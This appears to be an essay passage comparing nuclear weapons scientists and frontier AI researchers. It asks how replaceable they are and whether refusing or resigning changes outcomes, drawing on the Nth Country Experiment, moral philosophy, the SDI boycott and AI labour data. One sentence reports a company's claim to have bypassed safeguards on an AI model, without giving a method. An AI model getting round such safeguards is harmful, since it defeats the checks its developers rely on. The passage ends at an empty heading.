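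Rabi and Bethe, two physicists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, helped bring about the second rise in scientific training, which made scientists like them easier to replace. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Rabi urged President Eisenhower to train more scientists. Bethe told journalists and radio audiences that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. Kaiser shows from Bethe's notes that Bethe did not know where the figure came from. It covered engineering, agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics, and in physics the United States was ahead by two to one. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, and in its first four years the Act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. Just before it passed, American universities were awarding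 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

That took a long time, because demand was growing too. In the early 1950s Physics Today's *Scientific manpower* reported that the output of scientists and engineers was falling just as the AEC's plans were about to require many more of them. Until the mid-1960s the American Institute of Physics' placement service had more employers than job-seekers. By 1968 job-seekers outnumbered advertised posts by almost four to one, and in 1971 there were 1,053 job-seekers for 53 posts. If premise 3 is about physicists in general, their scarcity ended in the late 1960s, well after Livermore opened. A physicist who quit a weapons laboratory in 1955 could easily find other work, and the laboratory had trouble finding a replacement. By 1971 the physicist would have had trouble finding work, and the laboratory could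 easily have found a replacement.

### The Nth Country Experiment

A doctorate in physics did not make someone a bomb designer. In 1964 Livermore asked a few newcomers to see how much of the missing knowledge they could work out on their own. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after intelligence analysts' term for whichever country would get the bomb next. Analysts had spent the 1950s wondering which country would be fourth, and they adopted the term after France tested a bomb in 1960. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has compiled the fullest account of the experiment.

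Livermore began its Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Neither had worked on weapons. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers to strengthen its position abroad.

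They could use only published literature and had to avoid contact with classified information. The law treated any weapon design as secret from the moment someone thought of it, so they needed security clearances to read their own work. They could ask for calculations on the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow would reveal whether the work was on the right track.

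The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and presented the design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The three men had worked part-time, for a total of three person-years. They could have finished much sooner with the simpler of the two wartime bomb types, but they chose the harder one, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

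Dobson and Selden then gave classified briefings to the CIA, the AEC, the State Department and Los Alamos, in the style of a television news programme. According to the notice for the State Department briefing, three young physicists had produced "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the experienced Livermore designer who edited the report, had told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

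The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was such a success. Government censors blacked out most of the technical evaluation, but in the remaining text the reviewers wrote that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the predicted yield seemed "unwarranted". Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. Documents the National Security Archive published in 2025 count against the stronger form of this doubt. They show that Frank began the briefings by saying two facts about the experiment were unclassified: it had used only open sources, and it had succeeded. But the public documents do not show how large the explosion would have been, and Livermore based its verdict on calculations because nobody built or tested the bomb.

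The result also depended on who took part. At one briefing someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its recruits strictly, and all three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and an appendix to the report discusses possible security leaks there and in the open literature. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb could be built and had twenty years of published research to read.

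A real Nth country would have spent most of its money on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that undergoes the chain reaction. An appendix to the report estimated that a typical plutonium plant would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. It would need a staff of several hundred, compared with the three people who had produced the design. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

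The experiment gives a rough estimate of the effort needed to replace the scientists of 1945 as designers of a first bomb, in a state that already had the material. By the mid-1960s, that was about three person-years of work by three very able beginners. But the United States already had its first bomb, and its laboratories were designing small, efficient hydrogen bombs. The three physicists wrote that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

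### The skill that documents leave out

In the briefings, Frank recalled a common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) develop this point into a full theory, arguing that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If a country stopped designing weapons and its designers died without training anyone, their skill would disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb as much as copy it.

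Mackenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* from wartime Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them engineers working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the test yield came within 25 per cent of it. They used the same judgement to decide when to trust the programs and whether a scratched part mattered. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook but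 gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working alongside senior designers who reviewed every proposal. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

Further evidence is the trouble countries had in copying a bomb. The Soviet designers had Fuchs's description and Stalin's full support, and still took four years. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and several of them wrote down what they remembered in a manual. A 1944 plan called for fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, but by early 1952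 there were over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The bomb Britain tested that October differed from the one it had set out to copy. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years. One of them said that having the design, like having a recipe, did not guarantee success at the first attempt.

MacKenzie acknowledges weaknesses in this argument. All these countries had to produce their own fissile material, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken them. Their first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the theory that newcomers lack essential skill. Designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie answers that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement was essential, and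 so did the computer specialists. But most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and older, bulkier designs allow more error. In their newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

Michael Dennis reached a similar view in "Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD", published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013. He argues that a programme without tacit knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He adds that equipment can replace a skill over time. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire one of Ernest Lawrence's students to build it. Today a company can buy an accelerator. This raises the question of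 which skills in training AI models will last. Equipment has been slower to replace skill in weapons design. Iraq spent freely on foreign equipment and technical literature from the 1970s onwards but still had no final design by 1991, and MacKenzie names a shortage of skilled people as one of the main reasons.

States have also rarely been able to hire this skill from abroad. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed designers would work for countries such as Libya and North Korea. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that this exodus never happened, and that states with successful programmes had almost always staffed them with their own nationals. Many had sent their first generation of staff abroad to train in civilian nuclear laboratories. South Africa did this in the 1960s, partly under an American programme to spread the peaceful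 use of atomic energy, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

### A first bomb or an arsenal

The Nth Country Experiment and MacKenzie and Spinardi's research don't contradict each other, because they are about different jobs. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden showed that beginners could, at least on paper, replace the designers of a first, crude bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed members of a team that had to maintain and improve an arsenal of advanced weapons. Replacing that team would mean training several dozen people for up to ten years each, with nobody left to teach them.

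Premise 3 is therefore right about the first job. The exclusive knowledge of the physicists of 1945 was valuable for a few years but worth little by 1967, although other countries still had to produce the material and the hardware. For the arsenal, the premise is right about individual designers but not about the group. A team of eighty designers who each stay 25 years needs only about three recruits a year, and American universities produced an average of 800 physics doctorates a year between 1945 and 1975. A laboratory that always had some recruits in training could cope with a resignation or two. But training took ten years and only existing designers could provide it, so the government would have been in serious trouble if most of them had left together. Livermore needed about three years to produce a working design even though Los Alamos was still running and could help.

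So weapons designers as a group remained scarce. They never used that scarcity to limit what the bomb was for, and most probably did not want to, since the laboratories had chosen and trained them for the work. Many did use their authority as experts on one policy question, telling the government that testing should continue because without it nobody could be sure the weapons would work.

Designers can also become scarcer. By 1995 the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and Mackenzie and Spinardi reported that the number was falling fast as people retired. Ritchie argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that this loss of skill would help make disarmament hard to reverse. In a state that wants to keep its arsenal, each designer who retires without a successor makes the remaining ones harder to replace.

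## Whether refusing matters when someone else will do it

A laboratory that always has recruits in training can replace any one of its weapons designers, so a designer is unlikely to change a decision by leaving. Many scientists have also drawn the moral conclusion that they may as well do the work, since someone else will if they don't.

Stanislaw Ulam came close to this view when he defended his work on the hydrogen bomb. In a passage that Galison and Bernstein quote, he wrote that nobody should start projects that might end horribly, but that once such a possibility exists it is better to find out whether it is real. In the same passage, he called it conceited to think a thing "can't be done at all" without you. Los Alamos did build the bomb although several leading theorists had refused to help, which supports his point. But his remark applies only to people who refuse to work on the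 weapon in order to prevent it, and Bethe refused because he thought the work was wrong.

Spelled out, the moral argument runs like this:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work just as well and just as soon.
2. So the weapon will exist whatever I do.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

Step 1 is a claim about the labour market. Step 3 is the core of consequentialism, the theory that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. The argument also assumes that the scientist's choice affects nothing except the weapon. Two British philosophers criticized the argument in the 1970s. Bernard Williams rejected step 3, while Jonathan Glover kept it and looked for effects that the argument leaves out.

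### George the chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find a job. His wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research and wants to decline. The older man replies that the job and the laboratory will remain if George declines, and that the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older man made the offer partly because this zeal alarms him.

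George has no leverage, because the laboratory would do better without him. Utilitarians, the consequentialists who want the greatest total well-being, would conclude from this that he should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would come more slowly.

Williams wrote that many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what a rival would do in his place as for what he does himself, but Williams thought people have a special responsibility for their own acts. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments on which he has built his life. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

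The obvious objection is that George's integrity may harm other people, if his rival invents something deadlier than George would have. Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs such harm. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams accepted that Jim should probably do it, but denied that this was obvious. Jim can be fairly sure of saving nineteen lives, whereas George has only the older chemist's word about his rival and a guess about what the research will produce.

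A consequentialist can also distrust the older chemist's argument because any recruiter could use it. If scrupulous chemists always took the job when they heard that a worse candidate was waiting, weapons laboratories could hire them as well as the unscrupulous ones.

### Glover on making no difference

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist much like George, who admits that his country should not research chemical weapons but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber, since somebody else is always willing to do it. But he wanted to judge acts by their consequences, so he could not simply dismiss the excuse.

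Glover distinguished between making no difference and making a very small one. Suppose 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. He concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. An election is different, because a vote that does not decide the result does not affect who wins.

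One scientist will hardly ever decide whether a bomb exists, but how soon it arrives and how well it works are matters of degree. If 100 extra theorists would bring a weapon forward by 100 days, each is responsible for about a day. This reasoning fails if an equally capable person would replace a scientist who refuses, just as a bandit who stays at home saves no beans if another takes his place.

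Glover also rejected another common answer, which is to ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that a fair version of the question must describe the whole situation, including the equally qualified person waiting to accept. If everyone took such a job whenever someone else would otherwise take it, the same weapons would exist. Leaving out how others will behave changes the answer, but a state that reasoned this way, ignoring its rivals' likely reactions, might disarm alone and be destroyed.

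Glover was more hopeful that side effects could justify refusing. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may care less about. Her refusal on principle can make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she takes the job and secretly works slowly, she has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of her life.

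Glover admitted that these effects do not always decide the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job. George's situation is close to this, and Glover's method gives him no general reason to refuse.

Glover also considered a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. He objected that people who follow it keep their hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. He also thought that people confuse admiring someone with agreeing with what they do. If Jim says he cannot bring himself to shoot, Glover thought, he shows a fine trait that has too strong a hold on him. Glover also thought people could discount some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity, as an atheist discounts his guilt about missing church.

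Yet Glover noted that the good done by Solzhenitsyn's defiance was well worth the risk. He wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also described spirals in which each person who abandons a currency or a party makes the next more likely to do so. A refusal can start such a spiral, though nobody can tell in advance how many people it would take.

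### What a replaceable person can still change

Even someone whom the employer can replace may affect several things by refusing:

- The work may take longer, because the employer has to find and train a successor. The refusals of 1950 may have set the hydrogen bomb back by some months.
- The successor may be less able, since employers usually try their preferred candidate first. He may also be keener, like George's rival, which is good for the employer and bad for anyone the weapon might harm.
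- Other people may learn something. If a scientist gives up money or a career, outsiders have a reason to take her objection seriously, but only if she makes her refusal public.
- The group that does the work will contain one objector fewer.

The last effect can work against the person who refuses. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 scientists object to a project and 20 of them resign. The employer fills the vacancies with people who know what the job involves, and only one in ten of them objects, so the laboratory now has 12 objectors. If managers take notice only when a quarter of the staff complain, a protest could have worked before the resignations but not afterwards. The 10 objectors who stayed are also likely to be the ones who minded least or could least afford to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how, when leaving is easy, the people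 who care most go first and those who remain complain less effectively.

The same reasoning applies to safety-minded researchers who resign from AI companies. Something similar happened at Los Alamos in 1946, when many of the scientists most likely to object left and Bradbury kept a staff committed to weapons. Employers can also choose staff for their views. In May 1950 William Borden, Senator McMahon's chief aide, worried that people at the AEC who opposed the hydrogen bomb could not give it their best effort, and he wanted supporters appointed to vacant posts.

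Objectors who stay also do the work. To justify staying, the 20 in the example would have to expect their influence inside to outweigh their contribution to the project. If successors would have made the same contribution anyway, staying adds little to the project, so replaceability strengthens the case for staying to object, but not for staying and keeping quiet.

### The Star Wars pledge

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, a research programme with a proposed budget of $26 billion over five years. In March 1985 James Ionson, who ran its science office, told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to spend more, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.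 MIT's president, Paul Gray, answered that the university would not let itself be used that way.

That summer, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers argued that researchers who took the money would lend their institutions' names to a programme of doubtful scientific merit. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the programme. The society's *Interface with the Public*, a teaching guide on research ethics, notes that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so quietly.

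By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57 per cent of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*. By October, nearly 7,000 people had signed.

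SDI officials answered that they had plenty of people. Their recruiting drive in the spring of 1985 drew about 3,000 inquiries from scientists and engineers. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, believed that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering community had signed, and noted that very little SDI research was basic. Ionson maintained that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. In October 1987 a spokesman said that the boycott had had no impact.

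This was probably close to the truth as a claim about staffing. Even at Cornell, a department director estimated in Physics Today, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money for his research on growing semiconductor crystals. Some of the theorists who signed may never have wanted a contract, and so gave up little. But other signers expected signing to hurt them, and Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, gave them reason to worry when he told senators at his confirmation hearing that he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research.

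The pledge largely avoided the perverse effect of resignations, because professors could turn down SDI money and keep their jobs. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little control over who paid for their work, so for some of them signing might have meant promising to resign. They instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. By October 1986 more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed the letter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

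Two scientists did give up positions inside the programme. David Parnas, a computer scientist, left a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel in 1985 and became a public critic. He wrote that his decision would not stop the programme, but that it would not exist if everyone who knew it could not work refused to take part. In October 1985 Roy Woodruff resigned as an associate director at Livermore because, he said, Teller and a colleague had given Reagan and other officials an overly optimistic account of the laboratory's X-ray laser. He stayed at the laboratory in a junior post, with no assignments that would bring him to officials' notice.

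Some of Livermore's leaders still dissented after that. In March 1987 another associate director, George Miller, told Congress that the Soviet Union could easily defeat any defence the United States could deploy by the end of the century. Technical doubts may be more likely than moral ones to persist after a scientist leaves, because the successor sees the same test results.

The pledge did most to contradict the impression that scientists supported SDI. It reflected physicists' views fairly accurately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading opponent of SDI, commissioned an independent firm to poll 549 randomly chosen physicists, who opposed deployment by 62 per cent to 23. But they favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21, so the pledge may have made physicists look more hostile to the research than they were. Public opinion hardly changed in the pledge's first months.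 The share of Americans who thought such a defence could work was 62 per cent in January 1985 and 58 per cent in November.

John Kogut, one of the pledge's organisers, told The Christian Science Monitor that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reconsider and scrap it. In 1987 Congress was trying to cut about $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan had requested for the following year. Even after that cut, the programme would have received nearly four times what missile defence research got in 1983. A congressional aide who worked on the issue thought the boycott had contributed to the thin support for SDI, but could not separate its effect from that of the laboratory letter and a series of critical technical studies.

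## How many people can build a frontier AI model

SDI officials could dismiss the physicists' boycott because about 3,000 other scientists and engineers had asked about the work. An AI company facing a walkout would need replacements who could train its next model, and far fewer people can do that than understand machine learning. According to Premise 4, AI has a larger pool of able people than nuclear weapons had. Whether that is true depends on who counts as able: everyone trained in machine learning, the research staff of the frontier companies, or the few who can run a large training effort.

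### Counting the three pools

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 researchers who published mainly on AI between 2001 and 2021. About 7,500 of them worked in industry in the first decade and 18,000 in the second. By comparison, American universities awarded about 5,000 physics doctorates in all of the 1950s, when the country had about half as many people. A single paper can qualify someone as an AI researcher, while a doctorate takes years, so the two counts are not quite comparable. But the AI count leaves out engineers who never publish, and the field has grown since 2021. Submissions to NeurIPS, its largest conference, more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, to over 21,000.

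Companies rarely say how many researchers they employ. Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026 (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Combined with the research firm Sacra's revenue figures from the same filing, this implies about 5,300 staff. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Many of these people do not build models. The research organisation Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the largest category of job openings at both companies. If a third of Anthropic's staff worked on research and training, that would be fewer than 2,000 people.

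Nobody has a good count of the people who could run a large training effort. Aschenbrenner imagines a government project with a core team of a few hundred researchers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its December 2024 model, V3, lists about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff. Many people who contribute to a model like these could not lead the development of the next one.

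| Pool | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people in the United States | about 5,000 new physics doctorates in the 1950s | about 18,000 researchers in industry, 2011–2021 |
| Whole staff of one organisation | Livermore: about 4,000 in 1961 | Anthropic: about 5,300 in late 2026 |
| Core experts | about 80 weapons designers around 1976 | perhaps a few hundred at all companies |

The broad pool is clearly larger in AI than in nuclear weapons. But a single frontier company is about the size of a weapons laboratory, and its core team may be no bigger than the laboratory's group of designers. The core pool is larger in AI mainly because there are more employers. A company that lost its whole core team would have to recruit most replacements from its competitors.

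### What high pay shows

Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Ordinary employees at Anthropic cost the company more than $100,000 each per month, Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely cites billion-dollar pay packages as a sign that researchers at the leading companies are irreplaceable for now.

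Pay has risen fastest at the top. In the Census data, the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, at 2015 prices. Average pay in industry rose by only about 30 per cent between the two decades. The number of researchers more than doubled over the same period, so companies' demand for the best people must have grown faster than the supply.

But a company may pay one person a fortune even when others could do the job almost as well. Suppose it spends $3 billion on computing to train a model, and one candidate would make the training 5 per cent more efficient than the runner-up. She is worth $150 million more to the company. If she leaves, it loses the $150 million but still gets its model. She therefore has a lot of leverage over her salary, but could not get the company to give up a use of the model worth a billion dollars. These sums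 are realistic. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing are due to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried, which is five or six times what its staff cost.

Some of the money goes to keeping researchers from joining competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics describes companies putting researchers on "garden leave", which means paying them not to work. Such a salary reflects what the researcher would be worth to a competitor, and is weak evidence of how hard she would be to replace.

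Companies also hire whole teams. In June 2025 Meta recruited three researchers together from OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, a list compiled from press reports. A year later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic within days of two colleagues. Sanders and Schneier think companies are wrong to bet on star researchers, because teams do the most important science. They cite studies that found papers by larger groups have more impact. Hiring established partners suggests that companies partly agree, and it saves the new employer the years it takes to rebuild a working partnership. The old employer loses all the partners at once, which will hurt it more than a single resignation.

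### Companies take the teachers

The share of AI researchers in the Census data who worked in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Those who left a university for a company earned 63 per cent more than those who moved between universities. After moving to industry, researchers wrote about 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. According to a study that Sanders and Schneier cite, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

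While postwar universities trained the physicists' successors, AI companies are hiring away the people who would teach the next generation. Universities still give many graduates a good grounding in machine learning, but they can seldom afford the computing needed to teach large-scale training, so most people have to learn the hardest parts of the work inside a company. Two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre did build a language model, Apertus, and published its data and development process with it, but they did not design it to compete with frontier models.

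### How knowledge spreads

Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. DeepSeek later published three techniques that made its computing more than ten times as efficient, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris also interviewed current and former researchers at frontier companies, who generally believed that one expert could explain some ideas worth a tenfold gain to another in a ten-minute conversation. Harris and Harris want much tighter security at these companies, and their evidence for this claim is what insiders told them. The claim also assumes that the listener is an expert with a working training system.

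Experts also carry their knowledge from one company to another. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* counts 38 direct moves by technical researchers and research leaders between January 2025 and August 2026, 14 of them from OpenAI to Meta. The count comes from press reports, so it probably misses most moves by less famous people. Weapons designers, by contrast, had only two American laboratories to move between.

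AI companies also spread knowledge by selling access to their models. A rival learns nothing from a bomb in a stockpile, but a customer can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation.

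Some new companies have caught up quickly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years it was one of the leading companies. Its founders were already experienced, so its success shows how far a small group of veterans can get but is weak evidence about beginners. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, is better evidence that people can learn the work elsewhere. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it relied largely on young graduates of Chinese universities.

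Meta's experience points the other way. It had money, chips and years of published research, yet the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed many users. Within months it was making the enormous offers that drew researchers away from OpenAI. Meta's staff could read nearly everything relevant, but that was not enough to build a leading model, just as it had not been enough for the designers of Livermore's first failed bombs.

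Part of the missing skill is keeping a training run going and judging what to change when it goes wrong. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. They also adjusted the training settings by hand when the process became unstable. Others can now learn from Meta's published logbook, and public software handles some of these problems automatically. As a result, people who have never worked at a frontier company can train a model as good as those of a few years ago, just as beginners can reproduce an early nuclear bomb but not the latest one. Training the latest models requires knowing which ideas from small experiments will still work in a run many times larger than any before it, and that skill is scarce.

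### How long a lead lasts

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores on several mathematics and programming tests. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. The lead is longer if one counts the stronger models that companies have built but not released, but it is still short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests.

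Such short leads reduce the value of what any one researcher knows, because competitors will soon know it too. But they also make delays more harmful to the employer. If half the designers at Los Alamos had left in 1955, the armed services could not have bought their bombs from another country. An AI company that lost half its training team for six months could fall behind competitors and lose customers to them. Anthropic would be vulnerable, since many of its customers pay by use without multiyear commitments, and the five largest account for about a quarter of its revenue. A group of researchers who left together could therefore seriously harm one company while hardly slowing the industry, especially if they joined a competitor. That gives them more leverage over their employer's decisions than over what the technology is eventually used for.

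### Foreign researchers and security clearances

The companies recruit worldwide. In the Census data, the share of industry's AI researchers born in the United States fell from 51 per cent in 2001–2010 to 45 per cent in 2011–2021, while the share born in China rose from 15 to 19 per cent. The American-born share may be lower still at the frontier companies. A senior researcher at one of them told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that many employees were Chinese nationals, though this is one person's impression. Neither figure shows how many of these researchers have since become American citizens.

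Citizenship matters because the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a much milder restriction, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees of the company, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

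Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that applying the same rule to every company might make developing frontier models illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at all American AI companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month, according to a report cited by Just Security.

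Suppose 300 people could lead a large training effort and 100 of them were not American citizens. A state-run project open only to citizens would have 200 candidates, and fewer after vetting, since investigators would scrutinize anyone with family in China. Each person who passed would be harder to replace because fewer others could do the job. Premise 4 might therefore hold for companies that hire worldwide but not for a government that can't.

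Harris and Harris accept that strict vetting would exclude some of the best people from the project. They propose expanding the Limited Access Authorization, which lets American national laboratories employ some foreigners on classified work, and replacing the ordinary clearance process, which intelligence professionals told them was too slow. The Manhattan Project took a similar risk in employing foreigners. Fermi, Bethe, Teller and Szilard had all come from Europe, as had the spy Klaus Fuchs. Fear of another Fuchs might lead a government to reject some of its best candidates, who could then go to work for another country.

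## What staff pressure has achieved at AI companies

If scarcity gives specialists a say over how their work is used, the few people who can lead the training of a frontier model should have one. Since 2018, AI staff have pressed their employers over military contracts, who should run a company, and how fast the technology should advance. They have won outright twice, but neither victory prevented the technology from being used in a way they opposed.

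### Two early victories

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google's managers first defended the contract but then decided not to renew it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. They also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the project continued under Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lovely notes that the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's models through Palantir.

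OpenAI's staff won more quickly. On 17 November 2023 the company's board, whose duty was to a non-profit mission rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a new AI laboratory and jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within a week, and most of the board left.

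The signers risked little by making that threat, because Microsoft had promised to hire them all. If they had left, OpenAI would have had almost no staff. But the dispute was about who ran OpenAI, not what its models were for. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, agreed that the board should resign but did not sign, partly because the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. The old board was the one body that could formally overrule OpenAI's managers, so the staff used their leverage to remove a check on the company.

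### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

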